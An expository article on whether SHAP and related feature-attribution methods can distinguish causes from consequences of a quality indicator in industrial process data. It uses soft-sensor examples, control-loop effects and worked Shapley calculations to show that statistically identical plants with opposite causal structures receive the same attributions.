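# Can feature attributions tell causes from consequences in industrial process data?

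## Process data, soft sensors and the question engineers ask of a model

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input a number that measures how much it contributed. In the process industries, such as oil refining, chemicals, steel and cement, engineers apply these methods to models that estimate a quality or performance figure from sensor readings. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory. The engineer usually gets a ranking of sensors. A sensor can rank high because it measures something that affects the quality of the product, or because its reading responds to that quality. It is natural to read all the top sensors as causes, but adjusting a variable that only responds to quality would not improve the product.

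### What a plant records

Thermometers, pressure gauges, flow meters and level gauges in a process plant produce a reading every few seconds. A database called the plant historian stores these readings, normally as averages over fixed intervals (Ziletti, *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, 2026). It also stores valve positions and set points, the target values that operators or recipes give to the automatic controllers. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (Samavedham and Lakshminarayanan, 2022) divides plant variables by how much control operators have over them. Operators can set the manipulated variables, mostly flow rates, but not the disturbances, such as the composition of a raw material. They try to keep the outputs, typically the temperature and composition of the product, on target.

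A key performance indicator (KPI) is a figure a plant uses to judge its operation. Chen, Li and Zio (2026), in *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, give product quality, energy consumption and pollutant emissions as examples, and note that these have become harder and more expensive to measure directly as processes have grown more complex. Quality often has to be measured in a laboratory. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, report that samples are taken once per eight-hour shift or once a day. Disturbances that affect quality can appear within minutes, according to *Semi-supervised Learning for Data-driven Soft-sensing of Biological and Chemical Processes* (2021), so a plant that waits for laboratory results may make hours of bad product before anyone knows.

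### Soft sensors

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from readings that are easy to measure.

In a distillation column that separates methanol from water, heat from the reboiler at the bottom drives vapour up the column. A condenser at the top turns the vapour into liquid, and part of that liquid, the reflux, runs back down and washes water out of the rising vapour. Suppose the laboratory measures the purity of the methanol twice a day. An engineer pairs each result with the temperatures, pressures and flows at the moment of sampling, fits a model to the pairs, and uses it to estimate purity every minute. A year of operation gives about 730 pairs for fitting the model and 525,600 estimates. This works because the readings carry information about purity. At constant pressure, for example, the temperature at the top of the column falls as the methanol gets purer.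 *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes how operators already use this relation to judge purity.

Real data sets are at least as lopsided. Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021), in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, studied a column at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava, where the soft sensor estimates the main impurity in the bottom product. More than two years of production gave them 32,061 points from the online instruments and 181 laboratory results. The sensor the refinery was using at the time is a short formula:

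impurity = a₀ + a₁ · (pressure at the bottom) + a₂ · (temperature at the bottom) + a₃ · (reboiler heat ÷ feed flow)

When a new laboratory result differs too much from the estimate, a routine correction shifts a₀. Operators can set the heat per unit of feed, which is one of the formula's inputs. The temperature at the bottom, another input, is more of a symptom, because pressure and composition determine the temperature of a boiling liquid. Both inputs improve the estimate, but the fitted coefficients don't show which one is the symptom.

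An engineer could in principle write down the physics instead, but the mixture in the Slovnaft column has too many unknowns for the plant data to determine. Worsley Alumina, a refinery in Australia, had a similar problem with the moisture of its product, which its laboratory analyses twice a day. Its earlier soft sensors all used physical models, but its engineers had not managed to build one for moisture, so they fitted a model to data, as the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported in *Soft sensors win hard jobs*. Models learned from data are popular largely because they need little knowledge of the process and are quick to build. Lawrence and colleagues found that neural networks made up nearly half of the data-driven methods in the soft-sensor literature from 2015 to 2023. Of the 534 publications they sorted by type of evidence, 414 used industrial data, but only 13 reported a soft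 sensor in industrial use.

Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees are black boxes because a person cannot follow how the inputs lead to the estimate. In *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, Cao, Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between simple linear models, which are easy to read but may miss nonlinear behaviour, and deep networks, which capture it but do not show operators why the estimate moved. Attribution methods are meant to keep the accuracy of complex models while partly explaining their estimates. But Cao and colleagues also warn that an easily measured input may have no causal effect on the quality variable, which makes attributions harder to interpret.

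### Control loops, dead time and recycle streams

In a control loop, a controller reads one variable and adjusts another to hold the first at its set point. A room thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and opens or closes the heating valve. Most of the important variables in a plant are in such loops, which affect the data in unusual ways.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple control loop. The controlled variable P is the sum of the controller's output O and a disturbance D, so P = O + D, and the controller changes its output in proportion to the gap between P and the set point R, so dO/dt = k(R − P). With the set point fixed and k at 100, the correlation between O and P over a run of 1,000 seconds was 0.002, although each acts directly on the other. The correlation between D and O was −0.999, although the disturbance reaches the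 controller only through P. Both results arise because the loop works well, keeping P almost constant by moving O opposite to D. In plant data, a well-controlled temperature can therefore look irrelevant, while the position of the valve that controls it reflects the whole history of the disturbances.

Dead time is the delay between a change at one point of a process and its first visible effect at another. Liquid that flows at one metre per second needs two minutes to travel 120 metres of pipe, and no instrument at the far end can register a change sooner. After the dead time the effect usually builds up gradually. Control engineers describe the two together by a simple rule, which Ziletti uses to generate artificial plant data:

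y(t) = y(t−1) + (x(t−ϑ) − y(t−1)) / τ

Here x is the variable that changed, y the one that responds, ϑ the dead time, and τ a constant that sets how slowly y responds. A cause comes before its effect, so the order of events can help identify causes, but only if the time stamps are right. If the laboratory receives a sample at eight and the historian files the result under eleven, any effects of the sample's quality between eight and eleven appear to come before their cause.

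The piping diagram also can't reliably show which readings are causes and which are consequences, because a downstream variable can drive an upstream one. A tank with one pipe in and one pipe out is a simple example. Samavedham and Lakshminarayanan write its balance as A · dh/dt = Q₁ − Q₂, where A is the cross-section of the tank, h the level, Q₁ the inflow and Q₂ the outflow. If the tank drains by gravity, more inflow raises the level and a higher level pushes out more liquid, so the causal order follows the pipe. If operators instead set the speed of a pump on the outlet, and a level controller adjusts the inlet valve, the order reverses. When the operators speed up the pump, the level drops, the controller opens the inlet valve and the inflow rises. The outflow now drives the level and the level drives the inflow, although the pipes and instruments are in the same places. Plants work this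 way whenever they fix the production rate near the outlet end.

Influence can also travel against the flow without a controller. A clogged filter downstream raises the pressure in the vessels before it. Many plants also have recycle streams, which return unreacted material or substandard product to an earlier stage, so a flow meter at the front of the plant partly records what happened at the back an hour earlier. Each stage in such a loop is both upstream and downstream of the others. The Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant widely used to test fault diagnosis, has a recycle unit alongside its reaction and separation units, according to *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025).

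### Causes, consequences and common causes

Engineers can tell whether a variable is a cause or a consequence by changing it and observing what happens. Suppose the KPI is the purity of the methanol from the column described above, and the column pressure stays constant.

A variable is a cause of the KPI if changing it changes the KPI. The reflux flow is a cause, because sending more liquid back down the column makes the methanol purer. A consequence changes when the KPI changes, but altering it does not affect the KPI. The thermometer reading at the top of the column is a consequence, because the composition of the boiling mixture determines its temperature. Heating the probe with a heating tape would raise the reading without changing the purity of the methanol.

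Two variables can move together because of a common cause, such as the weather, even when neither affects the other. A cold night cools the column, which changes the separation, and also cools a water tank in the yard. The tank's temperature then helps to predict the methanol's purity, but warming the tank will not make the methanol purer.

A causal graph is a diagram of these relationships, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the column, arrows run from reflux, reboiler heat and the weather to purity, from purity to the top thermometer, and from the weather to the water tank.

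The act of setting a variable from outside is an intervention, written do(X = x). In the graph it removes every arrow that points into X, since the usual causes of X no longer decide its value. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, define confounding as the gap between what one would predict after observing a value of X and what happens after setting X to that value. The reflux shows how large the gap can be. Operators raise the reflux when they expect purity to fall, say because the feed has become more watery. In the records, high reflux may therefore go with low purity:

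- E[purity | reflux = r], the average purity at times when the reflux happened to be r, may go down as r goes up.
- E[purity | do(reflux = r)], the average purity if someone sets the reflux to r whatever the feed is doing, goes up with r.

A model that learned the first relation predicts well as long as the operators keep behaving as they did. Desai and colleagues show that the same problem arises under automatic control, where an ordinary least-squares fit to data from a working control loop can give an effect the wrong sign.

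Feedback also complicates the definitions. The top thermometer's reading is purely a consequence only while nobody acts on it. If the thermometer is connected to a controller that moves the reflux valve, a false reading moves the valve, which changes the purity, and the causal graph then contains a cycle. One remedy is to give each variable a separate node for each moment, so that purity at noon affects the thermometer at noon, which affects the reflux a minute later, which affects purity after that. This removes the cycle because no arrow points back in time. Whether a reading is a cause therefore depends on the control scheme as well as the chemistry, and rewiring a controller changes the plant's causal graph. A soft sensor's estimate can also become a cause, because a successful soft sensor is often used as the measuring device in a control loop.

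### Two questions

An engineer who opens a ranking of sensors may want to know which variables the model relies on, or which ones would change the KPI if we changed them. Attribution methods try to answer the first question, which requires only the model and some data. The answer to the second depends on the plant, not on any trained model.

The answers can differ completely. Suppose the soft sensor for the methanol column uses only the top thermometer. An attribution will correctly assign the whole prediction to the thermometer and nothing to the reflux, because the reflux is not an input to the model. Yet the operators should adjust the reflux. The soft sensor is not at fault, since a consequence of purity is a good input for estimating it, often better than any cause. But a consequence is useless for correcting purity because, as Ziletti puts it, a merely correlated variable "is no lever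 for intervention".

People have a respectable reason for confusing the two questions. In *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?*, Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) draw on a project on predictive maintenance in electric vehicles, metro trains, steel plants and wind farms. They observe that explanation methods describe how a model's input relates to its output, but industrial users want to learn about the process behind the data, which is often as much of a black box as the model. They argue that a model that predicts well must hold important knowledge about that process. This seems right but incomplete. The link between purity and the top thermometer is real knowledge about the column, and it supports a prediction, but whether it also supports an adjustment depends on the direction of causation.

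Ziletti generated 1,190 artificial batch plants with known causal graphs and ranked each plant's recorded variables by their correlation with the target, allowing for delays. On 33% of the plants, the top-ranked variable was a consequence of the target, so reading it as a cause would have been wrong. Consequences made up only about one in nine of the candidates. Correlation is a cruder tool than SHAP, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to contrived examples.

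### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical argument can establish what an attribution measures and whether any calculation on the same data could show which variable is the cause and which is the consequence. Its conclusions apply to every plant that meets its assumptions, but they don't show how often causes and consequences are impossible to tell apart in real plants.

Simulated plants allow a direct check because their makers know the causal graph. Ziletti reran a simulated plant with the same random noise and changed one variable slightly. Changing a cause changed the target, but changing a consequence, or a variable related to the target only through a common cause, had no effect on it. Real plants cannot be rerun this way. However, Ziletti says the generator reproduces only the causal structure of a batch process, not its physics.

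Factory experiments come closest to answering the second question. In these, someone changes a setting singled out by an attribution and then watches the KPI. Samavedham and Lakshminarayanan regard well-planned experiments as the way to learn cause and effect in a process and call routine plant data "typically information poor". But experiments take up production time, and one success on one line shows that a particular setting mattered there, but not that attributions find causes in general.

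Reports from running plants cover a wider range of situations, but with less control. They can show which sensors ranked highest and whether the engineers found the ranking plausible. Plausibility is weak evidence that those sensors measure causes, because an engineer will recognise a familiar consequence as readily as a familiar cause. Studies of engineers at work examine how people read a ranking and what they check before they act on it.

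## How SHAP and similar methods compute an attribution

The game theory behind SHAP dates from 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn a payout together could share it fairly. SHAP treats the model's inputs, or features, as the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for the current readings and its average prediction. If a soft sensor estimates the purity of methanol at 97% and its average estimate is 95%, the SHAP values of all its features add up to two percentage points.

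### The Shapley formula

Dividing the gap among the readings is hard because how useful a reading is depends on which others the model already has. For example, the temperature at the top of the methanol column indicates purity much better when the model also has the pressure.

A coalition, S, is any set of features with known readings. The value function, v(S), gives the prediction for someone who knows only those readings. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, describe the calculation in terms of order of arrival. Put the features in a random order, reveal their readings one at a time, and note how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For M features, the value of feature j is

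φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain j, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when j joins S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j: there are M! orders in total, the members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the features after j can follow in (M − |S| − 1)! orders.

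Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write the sum out for three features. For feature 1 it is

φ₁ = ⅓ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ⅙ [v(1,2) − v(2)] + ⅙ [v(1,3) − v(3)] + ⅓ [v(1,2,3) − v(2,3)]

Feature 1 comes first in two of the six orders and last in two others, so each of these positions has a weight of ⅓. In the remaining two orders it comes second, once after feature 2 and once after feature 3.

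Shapley's rule is the only division rule with all four of the following properties. The values add up to the whole amount (efficiency). Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value (symmetry). A feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero (dummy). If one model is the sum of two others, a feature's value in it is the sum of its values in those two (linearity). These properties, often cited as the reason to trust SHAP, govern only how to divide v, not what v should be. The same model can have several value functions, each with its own exact Shapley values.

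### Filling in the missing readings

A soft sensor with thirty inputs normally cannot run on only three, so to compute v(S) for a set S of three inputs, the software has to fill in values for the other twenty-seven.

The marginal value function draws them from their overall distribution:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here x_S stands for the current readings of the features in S, and X_rest for random values of the others. In practice the software takes many rows of past data, overwrites the columns in S with the current readings, runs the model on each altered row, and averages the results.

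The conditional value function draws the missing readings from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This amounts to averaging the model's predictions over only the past rows in which the columns in S had their current values. Few rows match exactly, so the software has to estimate the conditional distribution, which is difficult with many features.

Suppose the only known reading is an unusually high temperature. The marginal version fills in the pressure from any day in the records, while the conditional version uses only days when the temperature reading was about as high. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Readings from sensors on the same plant are rarely independent.

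Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and defined it with the conditional version. To make the calculation manageable, they assumed the features were independent, so their method estimates the marginal version. Much of the later dispute stems from this substitution.

### A worked example

For example, suppose a soft sensor predicts a KPI from two features with the formula f = 0.2X + 0.8Z. Both features have a mean of 0, X has a variance of 1, Z has a variance of 2.25, and their covariance is 1 (a correlation of about 0.67). A plant in which X affects the KPI and Z responds to the KPI can produce this model. If the current reading is X = 1 and Z = 1, the prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0, so the Shapley values of X and Z must sum to 1.

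The conditional version needs the average of each feature given the other. If the readings follow a joint normal distribution, these averages are

- E[Z | X = 1] = covariance ÷ variance of X = 1 ÷ 1 = 1
- E[X | Z = 1] = covariance ÷ variance of Z = 1 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 0.444

The marginal version uses the overall average, 0, for whichever feature is missing. That gives the following values for the four coalitions:

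| Known readings | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.2 | 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 1 = 1 |
| Z only | 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 · 0.444 + 0.8 · 1 ≈ 0.889 |
| X and Z | 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 1 = 1 | 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 1 = 1 |

Two features can arrive in two orders, so each order has a weight of ½. The marginal Shapley values are

- X: ½ (0.2 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.2
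- Z: ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.8

and the conditional ones are

- X: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.889) ≈ 0.56
- Z: ½ (0.889 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) ≈ 0.44

Both pairs add up to 1, but Z ranks first in the marginal version and X in the conditional one, for the same model and the same reading.

For any linear model, the marginal values are each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The conditional values also include the effect of a feature on the expected values of the others. When X is added first, the expected value of Z rises from 0 to 1 and the prediction rises to 1, so adding Z afterwards doesn't change it.

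Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for the conditional values of a linear model with two features. When both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ, the first feature gets

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

where β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients. After rescaling Z to a variance of 1, this again gives 0.56 for X. If β₁ is zero, the first feature still gets ρβ₂x₁/2, although the model ignores it.

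### What the software computes

Thirty features form more than a billion coalitions, so SHAP software needs shortcuts.

Kernel SHAP works with any model. It samples some of the coalitions and computes v for each by filling in the missing features from a background dataset, usually part of the training data. It then fits a linear regression to the results, with one column per feature that holds a 1 if the feature is in the coalition and a 0 if it is not. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression coefficients are the Shapley values if all coalitions enter and a coalition of size s has the weight

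(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is largest for coalitions that contain very few or nearly all of the features. Because Kernel SHAP takes the missing readings from the background data without regard to the known ones, its values are marginal.

Tree SHAP is a faster method for decision trees and ensembles of them. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default setting computes "interventional" values, another name for marginal ones, when the user supplies a background dataset, and uses a "path-dependent" method otherwise. The documentation recommends a background dataset of 100 to 1,000 rows.

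When the path-dependent method reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training rows that went that way, a count stored in the tree. The result can depend on the order of the splits. Suppose sensors A and B each read high or low. Both are high in 60% of the training rows, both are low in 20%, only A is high in 10%, and only B is high in 10%. The model predicts 1 if both are high and 0 otherwise, and both are currently high.

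A tree that splits on A first gives these path-dependent values:

- With only A known, the method goes down the "A high" branch, where 6 in 7 rows have B high, so v(A) ≈ 0.86.
- With only B known, it weights the first split by the overall share of rows with A high, so v(B) = 0.7.
- With v(∅) = 0.6 and v(A,B) = 1, sensor A gets about 0.28 and sensor B about 0.12.

A tree that splits on B first makes the same predictions but swaps the two values. The exact marginal and conditional calculations both give each sensor 0.2 for either tree. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) and *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) use examples of this kind to prove that path-dependent values can differ between trees that make the same predictions. A path-dependent ranking may therefore partly reflect how the training algorithm built the trees.

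The path-dependent method aims at conditional values, but Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) warn in *shapr* that it is often severely biased. They also found that almost all SHAP packages compute only marginal values, and their package, shapr, is meant to provide conditional ones. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which estimates conditional values with neural networks trained in advance on many tables of data, calls the conditional version the standard one. A factory study that mentions only "SHAP" therefore leaves readers to guess the value function from the software and its settings.

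### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model in the neighbourhood of one reading. It makes altered copies of the reading, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the attribution. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and that Kernel SHAP is essentially LIME with the weights that produce Shapley values. Aas and colleagues add that SHAP compares a prediction with the average over all cases, while LIME compares it with the average over similar cases. During a week of unusually watery feed, SHAP may therefore attribute much of a low purity estimate to the feed, while LIME may attribute little to it because the similar cases also have watery feed.

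Integrated gradients is a method for models with a smooth output, such as neural networks. It starts from a baseline reading x′, moves in a straight line to the current reading x, and adds up the model's slope along the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline, so they depend on which baseline is chosen. With a baseline of X = 0 and Z = 0, the worked example again gives 0.2 and 0.8, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere. The method does not work for decision trees, because their output changes in steps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

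The methods often disagree on complex models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### From single predictions to a ranking

The ranking of sensors that an engineer usually sees combines many predictions. For each feature, the software averages the absolute SHAP values over m rows of data, as in the formula from *φ-Table* (2025):

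Iⱼ = (1/m) · Σ |φᵢⱼ|

where φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j in row i. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling out, but it also removes their sign, so the ranking does not show whether a higher reading raises or lowers the prediction.

In the worked example, with normally distributed readings, the marginal scores are about 0.16 for X and 0.96 for Z, and the conditional scores are about 0.45 for X and 0.83 for Z. Z ranks first in both cases, although X had the larger conditional value at the reading X = 1, Z = 1. Z's score is about six times X's in the marginal case but less than twice X's in the conditional case.

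Engineers also use such scores to decide which sensors to drop from a model. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, 2025) proves that this can go wrong, because a feature can have a SHAP value of zero on all the data and still affect the model's output. The paper proposes shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores. This deliberately creates combinations of readings that never occurred together, which is what critics of marginal values object to.

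### The dispute over the value function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal expectation, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation to the conditional one, is the right definition. They consider a model that uses only the first of two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. When both are 1, the conditional version gives x₂ an attribution of 0.25 even though the model never uses it, while the marginal version gives it 0.

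Their general argument treats the model as a small causal system in which the inputs cause the output. If someone sets the inputs in S and leaves the others as they would have been anyway, the expected output is

E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

which is the marginal value function. Conditioning would let the known inputs change the distribution of the others, as if setting one input affected the rest.

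Aas and colleagues object that the marginal version evaluates the model on combinations of readings that hardly ever occur. In the worked example, the software computes v for X alone by setting X to 1 and drawing Z from all the data, so about one draw in 44 has Z at −3 or below. Among the plant's records with X near 1, only about one in 6,000 would have a Z that low. This isn't a problem for a linear model, which applies the same coefficients to every input. But a neural network or an ensemble of trees has had little or no training data for such combinations, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

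The choice between the conditional and marginal versions can reverse an explanation. In a model of mortgage default with 28 features, Aas and colleagues found one borrower for whom the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional version and lowered it the most according to the marginal version. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, found a similar problem in an outlier detector, using artificial data for which they knew the right explanation. The marginal calculation spliced readings together, which created additional outliers that distorted the attributions.

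Numerical tests have not settled whether to use marginal or conditional values, because each side scored the methods against its own definition of the true value. In a simulation with ten features, Aas and colleagues took the conditional values as true and found an average error of 1.182 for ordinary Kernel SHAP, 1.181 for path-dependent Tree SHAP and 0.199 for their best method. Janzing and colleagues found that marginal values scored better in tests on linear models, but they took the true value to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the marginal value. Both sets of results show how well software estimates a chosen quantity, so they are not evidence about which quantity to choose.

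Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They first tested a model that predicts loan defaults. They set each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal values. The second test used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 of 1,000 genes plus noise. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it shares credit among correlated features even when the fitted model uses only one of them.

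In the gene simulation, the response was computed from the genes, so none of the 1,000 candidates could be a consequence of it. The result therefore doesn't show that conditional values can tell causes from consequences. Sharing credit among correlated features helps when each candidate is either a cause or a feature that is neither cause nor consequence. In a plant, it can just as easily move credit to or from a sensor that responds to the KPI.

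Rozenfeld prefers the marginal version and argues that the conditional one treats correlation as causation. With two features, a conditional value is the average of the values under two opposite causal assumptions. In the worked example, X receives the full attribution of 1 if X drives Z, but only 0.11 if Z drives X. Its conditional value is the average, 0.56, whatever the real relation between them. This is a strong argument against reading conditional values as effects, but a weaker one against using them only to measure how much a reading reveals about the prediction, which involves no causal claim. Rozenfeld regards the problems of the marginal version as practical ones, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly.

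*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that when the data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible readings, someone can change a model outside that part to produce any desired marginal SHAP values without changing its predictions on the data. For example, if sensors X and Z always agree, the formulas 0.2X + 0.8Z and 0.8X + 0.2Z make identical predictions on every row, but the sensors' marginal SHAP values are swapped. Both formulas fit the data equally well, so the training procedure determines which sensor ranks first. Conditional SHAP gives both sensors equal credit.

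More recent work has not settled the disagreement. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model and argues that its SHAP scores are misleading even when computed exactly, in which case better estimation would not help. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) had analysts compare several versions. They rated as clearest the one that draws every missing feature separately, which creates even more impossible combinations than the ordinary marginal version. Clarity is evidently a poor guide to whether an attribution rests on realistic readings. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask authors to report theirs, including the value function.

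### What "interventional" SHAP intervenes on

The name "interventional" can suggest that this setting predicts the effect of changing the process itself, a misunderstanding that matters a great deal in a factory. According to the SHAP documentation, the setting handles dependencies between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference". The documentation cites Janzing and colleagues, who nevertheless state that they are "not talking about the causal relation between any features in the real world". They distinguish the true temperature in the column from the number that someone feeds into the model, and their intervention changes only the number.

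An engineer could carry out this intervention by typing a different temperature into the soft sensor, without disturbing the column. In the worked example, raising the input X from 0 to 1 raises the estimate by 0.2, because the input Z stays fixed. If the engineer changed X in the plant instead, Z might change too, and the KPI might change by much more than 0.2 or not at all. To calculate that effect from the data, the engineer would have to know how the plant's variables affect one another, so *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) adds a causal graph to the calculation.

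## Why a consequence can outrank a cause

In the worked example, the soft sensor 0.2X + 0.8Z gave Z four times as much marginal credit as X for the same reading. In the plant described below, which produces this soft sensor, X is a cause of the KPI and Z is a consequence. Another plant, with the roles of X and Z swapped, produces the same data and the same soft sensor.

### A plant whose top-ranked sensor is a consequence

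In plant A, X affects the KPI, Y, and Y affects Z:

- X has a variance of 1
- Y = X + e, where e has a variance of 1
- Z = Y + u, where u has a variance of 0.25

X, e and u are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. In the methanol column, Y could be the water left in the product and X the rate at which operators draw product off at the top. Z could be the reading of the top thermometer, which is higher when the methanol contains more water. The term e stands for everything else that affects the water content, such as changes in the feed, and u is the thermometer's error.

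The best linear predictor aX + bZ leaves an error that is uncorrelated with both X and Z. To find it we need the variances of Y (1 + 1 = 2) and Z (2 + 0.25 = 2.25), and the covariances, which are 1 for X and Y, 1 for X and Z, and 2 for Y and Z. The two conditions are

- for X: a · 1 + b · 1 = 1
- for Z: a · 1 + b · 2.25 = 2

Subtracting one from the other gives 1.25b = 1, so b = 0.8 and a = 0.2. Because everything is normally distributed, no nonlinear model can do better, and a neural network with enough data would learn the same formula.

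The model explains half of the variance of Y with X alone (R² = 0.5) and 90% with both X and Z. The thermometer therefore improves the soft sensor, but changing its reading, Z, does not change Y, because Z does not appear in the equation for Y. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, which is five times the coefficient of X in the model with both readings.

The coefficients reflect how precisely each reading predicts Y. Given X alone, Y has a variance of 1. The thermometer measures Y with an error variance of 0.25, a quarter as much, so the best estimate of Y gives Z four times the weight of X. With a better thermometer, whose error variance was 0.01, the coefficient of X would drop to about 0.01, although X would affect Y exactly as before. A worse thermometer would lower the coefficient of Z, but Z would still rank above X by average absolute marginal SHAP value as long as the thermometer's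 error variance was smaller than the variance of the water content.

Z also gets more credit than X when Shapley's rule divides R² instead of a single prediction. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) describes the rule for two correlated inputs. Each input gets the share of variance that only it can explain, plus half of the share that either could explain. In plant A, only X can explain 0.01 of the variance, only Z can explain 0.40, and either could explain the remaining 0.49, so X gets 0.256 and Z gets 0.644.

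### The same data from the opposite plant

Plant B runs the other way, from Z to Y to X:

- Z has a variance of 2.25
- Y = 0.889Z + noise with a variance of 0.222
- X = 0.5Y + noise with a variance of 0.5

Here Z could be an accurate measurement of the water in the feed, and X a crude analyser on the product tank. The covariance of Y and Z is 0.889 · 2.25 = 2, that of X and Y is 0.5 · 2 = 1, and that of X and Z is 0.5 · 2 = 1. Plant A has the same covariances and variances. So does a third plant, in which Y drives both X and Z, with X = 0.5Y + noise and Z = Y + noise.

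| | Plant A: X → Y → Z | Plant B: Z → Y → X | Third plant: X ← Y → Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best soft sensor | 0.2X + 0.8Z | 0.2X + 0.8Z | 0.2X + 0.8Z |
| Change in Y if someone raises X by 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in Y if someone raises Z by 1 | 0 | 0.889 | 0 |

The means, variances and covariances completely determine a joint normal distribution, so the three plants produce statistically identical records. An attribution method calculates its numbers from the records and the model, so the same records and model give the same numbers. A method that correctly marks X as the cause in plant A will therefore also mark X as the cause in plant B, where X is not the cause.

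This argument applies to marginal and conditional SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, and any future method that uses only these data and this model. Collecting more data doesn't help, because extra rows only make the estimates of the same covariances more precise.

Statisticians know this problem well. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, uses the same three graphs as a running example and notes that the effect of one end variable on the other is non-zero in one graph and zero in the other two. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) points out that the likelihood, the usual measure of how well a model fits, cannot distinguish them. According to *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs* (2019), two acyclic graphs with linear relationships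 and normal noise can produce the same distributions exactly when they are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. All three plants imply only one, which is that X and Z carry no further information about each other once Y is known.

The data can still rule out some causal structures. If X and Z were separate causes of Y, with nothing else connecting them, they would be uncorrelated. Their covariance of 1 rules that out. The three plants in the table remain possible, as do more complicated ones with extra arrows or hidden variables.

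### Assumptions that would separate the plants

The three plants are indistinguishable because their relations are linear and their noise is normal. With other kinds of noise, we can sometimes tell the causal direction from the data. Suppose that in plant A, X and e are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Their variances are still 1. If we predict Y from X, the error is e, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best line is 0.5Y and the error is (X − e)/2. When Y is 2 or −2, X and e are equal and the error is 0. When Y is 0, they differ and the error is 1 or −1. So the error is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, which shows that the regression runs against the causal direction.

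The LiNGAM method (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) finds causal graphs in this way. Ni warns that it has little information to use when the noise is nearly Gaussian, and that hidden common causes and measurement error also cause problems. The warning about measurement error matters in a plant, where every reading contains some.

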